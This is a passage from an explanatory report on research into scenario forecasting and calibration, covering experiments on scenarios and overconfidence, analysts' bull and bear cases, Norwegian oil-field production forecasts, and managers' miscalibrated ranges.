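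Asking a yes-or-no question about the bear case would not remove the bias, because the starting point would be 50% and the formula would again give 32.5%. A team can learn more by comparing the probabilities people give under two different sets of categories. In this model, moving from three categories to four raises the reported probability of the bear case by (1 − w)/6. A rise of five points therefore implies that w is 0.7, and the team can work back to the 25% that the evidence supports. This calculation depends on the model being accurate, but even if it isn't, a large gap between the two sets of answers would still suggest that the choice of categories is affecting them.

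*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training gave lower and upper probabilities. These also depended on the number of categories, so stating each weight as a range, such as 20% to 35%, to show that it is uncertain may not remove the effect.

Partition dependence also affects the "none of these" category that careful forecasters add. If the battery author had no evidence for such a category, the formula would still give it 7.5%. Support theory suggests that people give a catch-all too little weight, because it names none of the events it covers and so brings few of them to mind. Its weight could therefore be too high or too low, and a team might do well to list some of those events before choosing a number.

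### Whether scenarios reduce overconfidence

Planners often hope that several scenarios will make people accept a wider range of outcomes. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested this in two experiments. MBA students forecast quantities related to strategic issues they had chosen, such as a profit margin or a market share. Their ranges became wider after they used scenarios. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios counteract the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow by introducing another bias, in which a coherent story makes an unusual future seem likelier than it should.

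In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 people read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast a variable such as world population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. People who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who had read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make people less confident than reading one.

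*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests two reasons why Schoemaker's results conflict with Kuhn and Sniezek's. Schoemaker, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek, had no comparison group without scenarios, so his students might have widened their ranges only because they were answering a second time. His students also knew more about the topics they were asked about than Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology undergraduates knew about Chicago's murder rate fifty years ahead.

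The choice of measure probably matters too. Kuhn and Sniezek recorded both people's stated confidence and the width of the ranges they gave. The number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty about the variable, but confidence was no lower with two scenarios than with one. A forecaster might well feel surer of a range because it is wider, so Schoemaker's wider ranges are compatible with Kuhn and Sniezek's higher confidence.

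Neither measure shows whether the forecasters were right to feel as they did. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, could check this because they invented the data. They gave 68 business students charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. Demand varied at random around an average of 125 units, with a standard deviation of 12.5 for three products and 25 for the other three. One group saw only the charts. The other two groups also read a best case and a worst case for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. Everyone forecast the next week's demand, gave the chance that it would be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to produce.

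The ideal forecast was always 125 units. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 on average, those with mild scenarios by 24.3, and those with strong scenarios by 23.4. A commercial forecasting program missed by 10.7. Students with scenarios also made worse production decisions, mainly because their forecasts were worse.

The scenarios did not eliminate overconfidence either. Goodwin and colleagues calculated the standard deviation implied by each student's stated confidence. It averaged about 5 or 6 units in all three groups and hardly differed between the steadier products and the more variable ones. A standard deviation of 5 corresponds to roughly a 79% chance of being within 5% of the forecast. Even a forecast of exactly 125 would have had only a 38% chance of being that close for the steadier products and a 20% chance for the more variable ones.

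The larger errors seem to come from how students read the charts. They forecast too much when the latest week's demand was above average and too little when it was below. Scenarios made this worse. For the steadier products, each unit by which the latest demand exceeded the average raised the forecast by 1.06 units without scenarios and 1.52 units with them. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students believed whichever scenario agreed with the latest movement and discounted the other. They did not observe this directly, but it would explain why a balanced pair of scenarios pushed forecasts in one direction. The students rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5.

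This experiment is good evidence that people can treat irrelevant stories as information. It is weaker evidence that scenarios damage forecasts in general, because the stories had no connection with the next week's demand and students did best to ignore them. A real worst-case scenario about a supplier in trouble might contain information that a company's sales chart does not. The result on overconfidence is more troubling, since all three groups gave ranges that were much too narrow, and reminding students of good and bad outcomes did not correct this.

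Goodwin and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results. In work by Schnaars and Topol from 1987, optimistic, middle and pessimistic scenarios raised people's confidence in their sales forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate. Newby-Clark and others found that people predicting when they would finish a task concentrated on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones.

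Seeing opposing scenarios can also change the figures people forecast for each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), a companion paper by Goodwin and colleagues, describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a best or worst case came true. People who had seen both cases gave more extreme forecasts, and were more confident in them, than people who had seen only one, although seeing the other case should not affect the forecast. An author who writes both bull and bear cases may therefore set them further apart than two authors who each write one. This could improve coverage if the range would otherwise have been too narrow, but the author would also be more confident in each figure without having learned anything new.

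### Experts in a planning workshop

Phadnis and colleagues studied scenarios in a setting closer to the one in which companies and governments use them. They ran workshops at American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next thirty years. The agencies invited experts who knew the region, including transport executives, owners of freight companies and government planners. Each expert first judged the proposed investments without scenarios, then spent the morning working on one scenario with a group. In the afternoon the groups met, compared their scenarios and discussed which investments did well in all of them.

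Average confidence barely changed. At a state transport department, experts were highly certain of 46% of their recommendations both before and after the workshop. At a port, where Phadnis and colleagues used a finer scale, average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. But more than half of the individual judgements at the department and 69% at the port changed in the recommendation, the confidence or both.

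At the port, most of the changes in experts' judgements were in the direction the scenario suggested. After experts had worked with a single scenario, 63% of the changed judgements about investments that suited it had become more favourable. For investments that the group thought wasteful in that scenario, 69% had become less favourable. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall. Two teams that start with the same facts may therefore judge an investment differently if each closely reads a different scenario.

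In a third workshop, at a federal agency, experts chose among four ways of funding each type of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. They chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before seeing the scenarios and 50% of the time afterwards. A scenario exercise could therefore improve a plan by keeping options open, even if it didn't improve anyone's probability judgements.

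These results have no comparison group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice, and some judgements would have changed after a day of discussion even without scenarios. The 351 pairs of answers at the federal agency came from only 27 people, each answering 13 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent answers. Because the horizon was thirty years, nobody knows whether confidence of 81% was too high, and therefore whether the workshop failed to correct overconfidence.

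### From short tasks to strategy teams

Most of the laboratory participants spent minutes on stories that other people had written, about events for which they had no responsibility. A strategy team may spend months on its own scenarios, gathering evidence and arguing over each step, and some of this should improve its judgements. Goodwin and colleagues note research in which people who generated their own scenarios became less overconfident, and they suggest that groups might appoint members to argue for each extreme. Greater knowledge should also weaken the tendency to assign scenarios equal probabilities. But detail misled the forecasters in Istanbul and the doctors even though they were experienced too.

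The conjunction experiments may describe people who read a forecast better than those who write it. Writers can compare their scenarios, check that the probabilities add up, and ask whether a detailed story is more likely than its outcome alone. Readers usually see only the detailed story. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point about everyday judgement, where people rarely see both versions of a question together.

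Partition dependence is a problem mainly for authors, who decide how many cases to offer before they choose any weights. A direct test would give several strategy teams the same evidence and ask some to treat the bad outcomes as one case and others to divide them into three. If the teams with three cases gave the bad outcomes a much higher total probability, the weights would partly reflect the number of cases. The teams could then record what happened, to show which division produced better-calibrated weights.

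## Stock analysts' bull, base and bear cases

Experiments on scenarios usually end before anyone can tell which scenario came true. Many stock analysts, however, publish a bull, a base and a bear case for a company's shares, and readers can compare each case with the market price a year later. Research on these reports suggests that analysts give wider ranges to riskier companies. There is much less evidence on whether the ranges are wide enough, and almost none on whether the probabilities are right.

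### Morgan Stanley's rule

*Subjective Expectations for Variance and Skewness* (Chen, Li and Yang, 2025) traces Morgan Stanley's three-case format to the years after the dot-com crash of 2000, when regulators were scrutinising Wall Street research and the bank wanted its own to stand out. Its European research division introduced the format in 2003, and the rule of January 2007 extended it to the whole firm. Each valuation looked a year ahead, and analysts had to discuss what would drive it. Managers took analysts' use of the format into account when evaluating and paying them. A teaching case, *The Risk-Reward Framework at Morgan Stanley Research*, says the format was meant to focus analysts on the few uncertainties that investors were debating.

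Morgan Stanley's analysts may have been slow to apply the framework to every stock. *Morgan Stanley's Risk-Reward Views* (Weyns and Hurewitz, 2011) says it has been the basis of all the bank's stock recommendations since 2008, but Hashim and Strong found some Morgan Stanley reports from 2008 and 2009 that had no bull and bear cases.

The rule requires analysts to give valuations but not probabilities. Hashim and Strong explain that when analysts add probabilities, they use the weighted average of the valuations as their target price, the price they expect the shares to reach.

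Morgan Stanley assigned probabilities to its bull and bear cases for the Sensex, an Indian share index. *Sensex at 76,000 or 1,07,000 by December?* (Mudgill, 2026) reports a bull case of 107,000 with a 30% probability and a bear case of 76,000 with a 20% probability, both for December 2026. The base case is 95,000. If it has the remaining 50%, the weighted average is 94,800, almost the same as the base case.

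Even these weights would be hard to score. The bull case also assumes that oil stays below $60 a barrel and that the global trade war eases, while the bear case includes oil above $90 and an American recession. If the index reached 107,000 with oil at $80, a scorer would have to decide whether the bull case had happened.

### Wider ranges for riskier companies

Researchers usually measure an analyst's range by its spread, which is the distance between the bull and bear cases divided by their midpoint. In *Looking under the hood*, Bochkay and Joos (2017) give the example of a share with a bear case of 95 and a bull case of 190. The cases are 95 apart and their midpoint is 142.5, so the spread is 0.667.

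The main study of these spreads, *Can analysts assess fundamental risk and valuation uncertainty?* (Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2016), used reports that Morgan Stanley's American analysts issued between 2007 and 2010. Wider spreads predicted larger valuation errors in either direction and larger changes in the companies' underlying business. Analysts could therefore tell in advance which of their valuations were least reliable, which is a form of discrimination applied to uncertainty rather than to a yes-or-no event.

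The spreads became better predictors after the financial crisis. In *Thinking in Scenarios Improves Forecasts* (INSEAD Knowledge), Joos explains that analysts began to give more weight to each company's exposure to the whole market and less to the factors behind their own optimism. The ranges tracked risk more closely, which Joos calls better calibration, but the evidence does not show that they contained the right share of prices. The base cases were too optimistic throughout. All the reports in the sample came from one bank and date from after the rule began, so the study cannot separate the effect of writing scenarios from the effect of living through a crash.

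Chen and colleagues obtained similar results when they repeated the analysis, then extended it to 22,162 Morgan Stanley reports on 1,537 companies from 2007 to 2016. They converted each report into a forecast of variance, the square of the standard deviation of the share's return. To do this, they assumed that the price would end the year at either the bull or the bear case, and chose the probability that made the average equal the target price:

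p = (target − bear) / (bull − bear).

If the bear case is 67 and the bull case is 133, a target of 103 implies a probability of about 55% for the bull case and 45% for the bear case. Chen and colleagues compared the variance implied by these two outcomes with the annualized variance of the share's daily returns over the following year.

Among reports from the same month, an extra 0.10 of implied variance was associated with only an extra 0.045 of actual variance. By this measure, the analysts ranked companies by uncertainty in broadly the right order but tended to exaggerate the differences between them.

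The prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, predicted actual variance better than the analysts' ranges did. When the variance implied by option prices was 0.10 higher, actual variance was 0.072 higher on average. A company's variance over the previous year did about as well on this measure. When Chen and colleagues used all three predictors together, the analysts' ranges still improved the prediction slightly. After allowing for the month, option prices alone explained 39.7% of the variation in actual variance, and all three predictors explained 40.3%.

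Traders may still have been able to profit from this small addition. Chen and colleagues calculated the return from trading straddles, which are pairs of options that pay off when a share price moves far in either direction. Each month, the strategy bought straddles on the fifth of companies with the highest analyst-implied variance and sold them on the fifth with the lowest. It returned an average of 4.58% a month but lost 44.5% in its worst month. Chen and colleagues do not report deducting trading costs, which can be high for options.

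An investor who only wanted to know which companies were risky could have relied mostly on option prices. Most technology forecasts have no such market. A company forecasting battery sales would have to check the width of its range against a cruder measure, such as how much sales of earlier batteries varied.

Analysts also adjust their ranges in response to what companies tell them. Bochkay and Joos matched more than 4,300 Morgan Stanley reports from 2007 to 2012 with transcripts of the companies' earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer questions. Analysts gave wider ranges after large earnings surprises, good or bad, and narrower ones after calls with more positive language. The language mattered more in recessions and volatile markets. Bochkay and Joos also found that taking the tone of the calls into account helped analysts' ranges predict later valuation errors.

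### Whether the ranges are wide enough

Analysts could rank companies perfectly by risk and still give ranges that were much too narrow. If they all halved the distance between their bull and bear cases, the riskiest companies would still have the widest ranges. Testing the width requires coverage figures, which show how often the outcome fell inside the range. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hashim and Strong report any, and Joos and colleagues do not mention any in their abstract, so the coverage is unclear.

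Some indirect evidence suggests that the ranges were about the right width. Chen and colleagues inferred an average variance of 0.178 from the reports, and the actual average was 0.186. The medians were also close, at 0.101 and 0.097. However, these figures support that conclusion only if we assume that every price ends at one of the two extremes.

If the bull and bear cases are about equally likely, their variance is the square of half the distance between them. If that variance equals the actual variance, each case is about one standard deviation from the middle of the range. On a bell curve centred on the range, about 68% of prices would end inside it, 16% above the bull case and 16% below the bear case. The ranges would have to be about 30% wider to contain 80% of prices.

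Share returns do not follow a bell curve exactly, and similar averages can hide large errors for individual companies. Even if the 68% figure were accurate, readers could not judge it without knowing what the analysts meant by their bull and bear cases. A bear case would be in the right place if it was meant to be a price with a one-in-six chance of something worse. It would be too mild if it was meant to be the P10, which has a one-in-ten chance of something worse, and far too mild if it was meant to be the worst plausible outcome.

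The Sensex forecast shows how much the answer depends on the weight of the base case. With probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, the index has a standard deviation of about 10,700 points. The method that Chen and colleagues used ignores the base case's weight and would give 15,100 points, which is about twice the variance:

| | Bear (76,000) | Base (95,000) | Bull (107,000) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
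| Stated weights, with 50% on the base case | 20% | 50% | 30% | 10,700 |
| Two outcomes only | 39% | 0% | 61% | 15,100 |

If analysts who cover individual companies also think the base case has a 50% chance, their average implied variance would be about 0.09, half the actual figure. The same bull and bear prices can therefore look about right or much too close together, depending on the base case's probability, which many reports omit.

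Errors that changed from year to year could also cancel out in the decade's average. Ranges might have been too narrow before the crash of 2008 and too wide in the calmer years that followed. The comparisons between companies would not reveal this, because Chen and colleagues compared reports within each month. Analysts who underestimated the variance of every share by the same amount would get the same result as analysts who judged the overall level of variance correctly.

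### What the probabilities show

The probabilities in that study come from the researchers' formula, not from the analysts. The typical value can be worked out from the lopsidedness, or skewness, that Chen and colleagues report. With only two outcomes, skewness depends on nothing but p:

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)).

The median report had a skewness of −0.212, which makes p about 55%, so the typical target price was slightly closer to the bull case than to the bear case.

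This tilt could mean that analysts thought the bull case was more likely, or that they had set their targets too high. If an analyst with a bear case of 67 and a bull case of 133 raises the target from 103 to 110, the formula's probability for the bull case rises from 55% to 65%, although neither case has changed. Analysts may set targets too high because, as Hashim and Strong point out, optimistic reports can bring a bank trading commissions and underwriting business, and help analysts keep their access to a company's managers.

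The scenarios seem to reflect both information and optimism. In the version of their paper in Harvard's repository, Joos and colleagues report that lopsided scenarios predicted lopsided valuation errors but did not correlate with later changes in the companies' underlying business. They conclude that the valuations reflect both risk and other influences. Chen and colleagues also found that skewness in the scenarios predicted skewness in later returns, but it explained almost none of the variation. Option prices and past skewness were no better, so perhaps hardly anyone can forecast the skewness of returns.

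Chen and colleagues' test of crashes comes closest to checking a probability. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 20% over the following year. Judging by the averages in their regressions, this happened after roughly 17% of reports. If the bear case was less than 20% below the current price, they treated the analyst as giving a crash no chance. Otherwise they used the inferred probability of the bear case. A one-standard-deviation increase in this probability raised the predicted chance of a crash by 4.4 percentage points, or by 1.2 points after they allowed for option prices and the company's characteristics.

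The crash numbers therefore contain some information, but they are doubtful as probabilities. For a typical target price, the formula gives the bear case a 45% chance, so an analyst whose bear case is 25% below the current price counts as giving a crash a 45% chance. Chen and colleagues tested whether crashes were more common when this number was higher, but not whether 45% of the companies given a 45% chance went on to crash.

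Morgan Stanley reviewed about 70,000 of its scenario-based forecasts from ten years, according to Alpha Theory's *Capturing Alpha In Risk Rewards*. The bank turned the scenarios into buy or sell signals, and a little over half of them correctly predicted whether a share would beat the market index. Alpha Theory works with fund managers who make similar forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. The right benchmark might not be 50%, because a few very successful companies can lift an index's return above that of most of its members.

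The bank could use the same archive to count how many prices ended below the bear case, between the bear and base cases, between the base and bull cases, and above the bull case. For reports that gave probabilities, it could also compare them with the outcomes, after deciding which prices belonged to which case.

Such a count should use the price at the end of the forecast period. Some researchers instead treat a target price as accurate if the shares reach it at any time in the following twelve months. Hashim and Strong cite success rates of 54.3% on this measure for 818 targets set by leading American analysts and 33.1% for 10,939 targets for companies listed in Milan. This measure works poorly for scenarios because a volatile share could reach both its bull case and its bear case in the same twelve months.

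### Whether scenarios improve the target price

Writing a bull and a bear case might improve analysts' central forecasts, even if nobody can verify the weights. In the experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, reading scenarios made students' forecasts worse, but those scenarios were irrelevant and other people had written them. Analysts write their own, using a company's accounts and prospects.

Hashim and Strong tested this on 7,692 reports from 2008 and 2009 on 1,710 companies listed on American stock markets. No database recorded bull and bear cases, so they collected the figures by reading the reports. They measured each target price's error as its distance from the actual price at the end of the forecast period, divided by the share price when the report came out.

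A simple comparison of reports with and without scenarios would be misleading because analysts often choose when to include them. They were more likely to do so when a company's shares were volatile, for example, or when their bank had recently done business with the company. Hashim and Strong therefore used the characteristics of the company and the analyst to estimate how likely each report was to include scenarios, then compared reports with similar likelihoods.

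This matching cannot account for unrecorded characteristics, such as an analyst's confidence. A sensitivity test showed that the result of matching alone could change if an unrecorded factor altered the odds of including scenarios by 1%. To reduce this problem, Hashim and Strong also compared two groups of analysts. The first group wrote scenarios for some companies and not for others. The second group covered the same two sets of companies but wrote no scenarios.

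| | Target-price error for companies with scenarios, compared with companies without |
|---|---|
| Analysts who wrote scenarios for some companies | 24.0 points lower |
| Analysts who wrote no scenarios | 12.4 points lower |
| Difference between the groups | 11.6 points |

Analysts who wrote no scenarios were also more accurate about the first set of companies, so about half of the 24-point gap probably arose because those companies were easier to value. The remaining 11.6 points are the estimated benefit of scenarios. The average error in reports with scenarios was 48.9% of the share price. Without scenarios, it would have been an estimated 60.5%, which is 23.7% higher.

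Most other methods gave similar estimates. Two regression-based versions put the benefit at 11.1 and 11.3 points, but a model with stronger assumptions about why analysts include scenarios put it at only 3.3 points. The result held when Hashim and Strong removed Morgan Stanley's reports. The bank produced 75% of the reports with scenarios, so something else about it could have explained the result.

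The comparison still assumes that, without scenarios, the difference in accuracy between the two sets of companies would have been the same for both groups of analysts. This could be wrong if, for instance, analysts wrote scenarios for the companies they had studied most closely. The reports also date from a financial crisis and its aftermath, when thinking about a bear case may have been unusually valuable.

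If the estimate is right, scenarios are useful even when their probabilities are poor. But the improvement is small compared with the remaining error. An analyst who set a target for a $100 share would still miss by $49 on average, and sometimes by much more.

### Share prices and business results

Share prices are a convenient way to score analysts, but they test forecasts about a business or a technology only indirectly. A share's price depends on the company's profits and on how much investors will pay for each dollar of profit, and that amount can change quickly even if profits do not.

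In the Sensex forecast, most of the difference between the bull and bear cases comes from how much investors will pay for a given level of earnings. Company earnings grow by 19% a year over the three years to 2028 in the bull case and by 15% in the bear case. That would make earnings about 11% higher in the bull case by the end of the period (1.19³/1.15³ ≈ 1.11), but the index is 41% higher. Even with the bear case's earnings growth, the index could approach the bull figure if investors became more enthusiastic about Indian shares.

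Suppose an analyst's bull case for a battery company is a share price of $500, based on sales of 120 million batteries. The share price might reach $500 during a market boom even if the company sells only 20 million. Or competition might cut the profit on each battery, so that the share price stays at $200 even if the company sells 120 million. To test the analyst's understanding of the technology, a scorer would have to check the sales, costs and launch dates as well as the share price. The scorer would also have to adjust for changes in the number of shares, because if the company split each share into five, the $500 bull case would become $100.

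Analysts also forecast over a much shorter period than most technology strategists. A Morgan Stanley analyst's valuations usually look one year ahead, and the median gap between reports on the same company was 76 days, so the analyst has frequent chances to notice and correct mistakes. Someone who makes a battery forecast for 2030 may wait years to learn whether the bear case was too mild. Companies can wait similarly long to check forecasts of their own projects, but those forecasts directly concern costs, completion dates and sales.

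## Companies' own forecasts of projects, profits and loan losses

When a company decides to develop an oil field, it must estimate how much oil the field will produce, and within a few years it learns how good the estimate was. In Norway, companies must also give the government low, mean and high forecasts for each year of production. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, a government agency, keeps these forecasts confidential but has let researchers compare them with actual production.

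### Norwegian oil fields

Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, made the first public study of such forecasts. They started with 56 oil fields approved between 1995 and 2017. They shifted each forecast to start in the year production actually began, so that delays would not distort the comparison. For the 32 fields with usable ranges, they compared forecast and actual production over the first four years, which matter most to the value of an investment and usually come before the company spends more on the field.

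If the low and high forecasts were a P10 and a P90, about 26 of the 32 results should have fallen between them, but only 10 did.

| Production over the first four years | Share expected from calibrated ranges | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Below the P10 | 10% | 59% |
| Between the P10 and P90 | 80% | 31% |
| Above the P90 | 10% | 10% |

Production was below the mean forecast at 84% of the fields and less than half the mean forecast at about 30%. Chance is a poor explanation for the low coverage, even if the fields shared some bad luck. With a correlation of 0.1 between fields, the 32 results carry as much information as about eight independent ones, and coverage of 31% would still be more than three standard errors below the expected 80%.

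Two features of the method might make the companies look worse than they were. Norway's early guidelines did not specify which probabilities the low and high forecasts should represent, so some companies may have meant a narrower range than P10 to P90. Bratvold and colleagues also combined the annual ranges into a four-year range by adding the variances, which assumes that errors in different years are independent. But a field that produces less than forecast in its first year will probably do so again in its second. If four years are equally uncertain, independent errors produce a total range only half as wide as perfectly correlated errors would.

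*Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) largely avoids the second problem by using the companies' own cumulative forecasts. It covers 71 fields that started production between 1995 and 2020. After four years, about half of the results were inside the P10–P90 range, which should contain 80%, and about 40% were below the P10. Where companies reported both annual and cumulative figures, the cumulative ones were usually the sum of the annual ones. Adding them this way assumes that every year's error goes in the same direction, which should have made the ranges generous.

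The average shortfall in the first five years was around 20%. Total production caught up with the mean forecasts after about ten years, but by then companies had abandoned some disappointing fields and made large additional investments in the better ones. The original forecasts did not include those investments.

All these figures leave out delays, which were common. In the earlier study, 69% of projects started production late and 17% started early. The average delay was 202 days, about a fifth of the planned development time. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) measured the effect of delays on the same 71 fields. Two years after the planned start, the average field had produced about 60% of its mean forecast, and more than 70% of fields were below their P10.

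Late oil is worth less to an investor than early oil, so Nesvold and Bratvold also discounted production by 8.5% a year. Over four years, the discounted shortfall averaged 23.7% without delays and 30.6% with them. Assuming a constant oil price, delays therefore caused about 23% of the lost value, and the rest came from fields that produced less than forecast once they had started.

Companies forecast production more accurately when they expand a field that is already producing. Across 32 such redevelopments in Norway, total production was 8.3% below the mean forecasts, and forecasts improved slightly when the company had more years of production data. The forecast ranges were still too narrow. Forecasts for 40 Norwegian gas fields had the same faults as those for new oil fields, and were worst in the early years of production.

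The industry does not seem to have become more accurate with experience. The number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew more than sevenfold between 1995 and 2017. Bratvold and colleagues found that, over roughly the same period, forecasts became less optimistic until about 2008, then returned to their earlier level of optimism. The final years of that trend are doubtful because the newest fields had produced for only one to three years, when shortfalls tend to be largest. But Nesvold and Bratvold compared all fields after four years of production and also found that results had worsened relative to forecasts.

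### Correcting a forecast from past results

A company can correct for such errors by basing its starting estimate for a new project on the results of similar past projects, which form a reference class. Nesvold and Bratvold tried this in three ways.

The simplest method ignored almost everything the company knew about the new field's geology. Nesvold and Bratvold averaged the production histories of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields, giving more weight to fields of similar size, and scaled the result to the total oil the company expected to recover. They multiplied this curve by 0.4 for the P10 and 1.6 for the P90. These forecasts were much better than the companies' own. Average production was close to the mean forecast, and about the right share of results fell between the P10 and P90. The method still relied on the company's estimate of total oil, so it mainly corrected the estimates of how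 quickly the oil would arrive and how uncertain the amount was.

The other two methods kept the company's forecast but multiplied it by factors calculated from past fields. Nesvold and Bratvold chose the factors so that production would equal the corrected mean on average, with a tenth of results below the corrected P10 and a tenth above the corrected P90. One method applied a separate factor to each of the company's three figures, while the other calculated all three corrected figures from the company's mean.

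Suppose a company forecasts that a field will produce 5, 10.5 and 15 million cubic metres of oil in its first four years. Nesvold and Bratvold use these three figures to illustrate their scoring method, and their factors for the fourth year give the following corrections:

| | P10 | Mean | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's forecast | 5.0 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| Factors for the company's three figures | 0.424 | 0.793 | 0.993 |
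| Corrected forecast | 2.1 | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| Factors for the company's mean | 0.311 | 0.793 | 1.131 |
| Corrected forecast | 3.3 | 8.3 | 11.9 |

Both methods reduce the mean by about a fifth. When each figure has its own factor, the P10 falls by more than half while the P90 hardly changes. The companies' high forecasts were therefore about right, and their low forecasts were far too high.

The mean-only method gives a narrower range here because the example starts with an unusually wide range. Comparing the two sets of factors suggests that a typical company's P10 was about 73% of its mean and its P90 about 114%. With a mean of 10.5 million cubic metres, a typical range would be 7.7 to 12.0 million. The corrected range of 3.3 to 11.9 million is twice as wide.

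Nesvold and Bratvold tested the factors on fields left out of the calculation. Both methods removed most of the bias and performed about equally well, so the companies' low and high figures added little or nothing to the mean. Both were only slightly better than the forecast from abandoned fields, which Nesvold and Bratvold call dispiriting, given how much companies spend on modelling. Equinor, the largest operator in Norway, paid for the research.

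A correction based on past results works only if the bias stays the same. When Nesvold and Bratvold calculated the correction factors from fields that started production by 2013 and applied them to later fields, the corrected forecasts were still too optimistic. The factors also apply only to Norwegian oil. To correct the battery document in the same way, its author would need dozens of earlier sales forecasts for new batteries and the actual sales for each.

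### Why approved projects disappoint

Nesvold and Bratvold tested whether a company could predict which fields would fall short of their forecasts. They applied several machine-learning methods to 16 characteristics, including the field's size, the depth of the water, the complexity of the reservoir, the number of test wells and the oil price two years before approval. All the methods did worse than assuming that every field would have the average result. This is evidence against engineers' frequent explanation that a forecast was poor because the field was unusual.

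Fewer than 71 fields were available after four years, so this test could have missed weak relationships. Reservoir quality may matter, but the directorate updates its descriptions of quality after production begins, so they may reflect the results. Forecasters' own opinions of their forecasts do not seem to help either. Nesvold and Bratvold cite a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace in which project teams rated 75% of their production forecasts as good or excellent. Those fields did no better against their forecasts than the others did. A company therefore has reason to correct all its forecasts, including those its engineers trust most.

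Bratvold and colleagues consider two explanations for the optimism. Forecasters may make honest mistakes because they focus on the details of their own project and overlook how often similar projects run into trouble. They may also exaggerate deliberately, because a project with a higher production forecast is more likely to win approval. Nesvold and Bratvold add that forecasters and managers have often moved on by the time production starts, so they may never answer for the error.

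The main evidence for deliberate exaggeration, that forecasts were more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, is weak. When oil is cheap, a field has to produce more to be worth developing, so there is more temptation to raise the forecast. But Bratvold and colleagues compared oil prices with a smoothed trend in forecast errors, and two slowly changing series can easily appear related by chance. The oil price explained about 5% of the variation in the trend in the same year and 57% with a three-year lag. In the later study of individual fields, the oil price did not help predict the errors.

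Selecting projects by their forecasts could also produce a shortfall, even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose a company considers ten fields that would each produce 100 million barrels. Its engineers estimate 80 million for five fields and 120 million for the other five, so they are right on average. If the company approves only fields with estimates above 110 million, it will approve the five estimated at 120 million, and each will produce 17% less than forecast. The Norwegian data contain only approved fields, so selection may account for part of the 20% shortfall.

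Selection does not explain why the ranges were too narrow. When Nesvold and Bratvold lowered all the forecasts to remove the average optimism, the share of results inside the ranges barely changed, because the drop in results below the P10 was about equal to the rise in results above the P90. A P90 that is too low can also be costly, since the company may install too little equipment to process the field's oil.

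A company could learn more about its own incentives by keeping the forecasts engineers made before their projects began competing for money. If forecasts tend to rise as the decision approaches, without new data from the field, exaggeration is a more likely cause. Incentives also make it harder to correct forecasts using a reference class. Engineers who know that head office will multiply their mean by 0.793 can cancel the correction by raising their forecast by 26%.

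### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Executives also give ranges that are too narrow when they have no project to promote. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) uses more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market, collected between June 2001 and March 2011, mostly from chief financial officers. Each respondent gave an expected return for the next year, a P10 and a P90. The actual return fell inside these 80% ranges only 36% of the time, and 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters of the survey.

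The large number of forecasts makes this result look more certain than it is. All the executives surveyed in a quarter forecast the same return, and the surveys cover only about ten separate years, including the crash of 2008. Usually only 5% to 8% of the people invited replied, and they may have been more confident than those who didn't.

The widths of the ranges are stronger evidence. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns follow a bell curve with that spread, even a perfectly centred 14.5-point range would contain only about 34% of them. The narrow ranges alone are therefore enough to explain coverage of about 36%. Only 3.4% of the finance chiefs gave a range wider than 42.2 points.

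Finance chiefs who gave especially narrow ranges for market returns also tended to give narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Their companies invested more and had more debt, although Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that overconfidence was the cause.

Repeated feedback reduced overconfidence, but slowly. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) found that finance chiefs' average forecasts were unbiased and that the chiefs widened their ranges considerably after the market moved outside them. The trade publication Benefits Canada gives the average increase as about 7.5 percentage points, but good calibration would have required a further 23.1. Even those who had taken part longest remained overconfident.

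### Managers who weight five outcomes

The Survey of Business Uncertainty comes closer to testing scenario weights. Every month, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks managers of American companies for five possible rates of sales growth over the next year, from lowest to highest, and a probability for each. About 1,750 firms take part, according to *Surveying business uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2022). The answers are confidential, so managers have little reason to slant them to impress investors or win approval for a project.

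Barrero's *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (2019) compared the answers from October 2014 to May 2019 with what happened. The probability-weighted averages were not too optimistic, as managers expected sales to grow by 4.0% on average and sales grew by 5.4%. But their weights implied that they would miss by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and they missed by 18.3.

An invented set of answers with a similar average and spread shows how large this error is:

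| | Lowest | Low | Middle | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | −6% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| Probability | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

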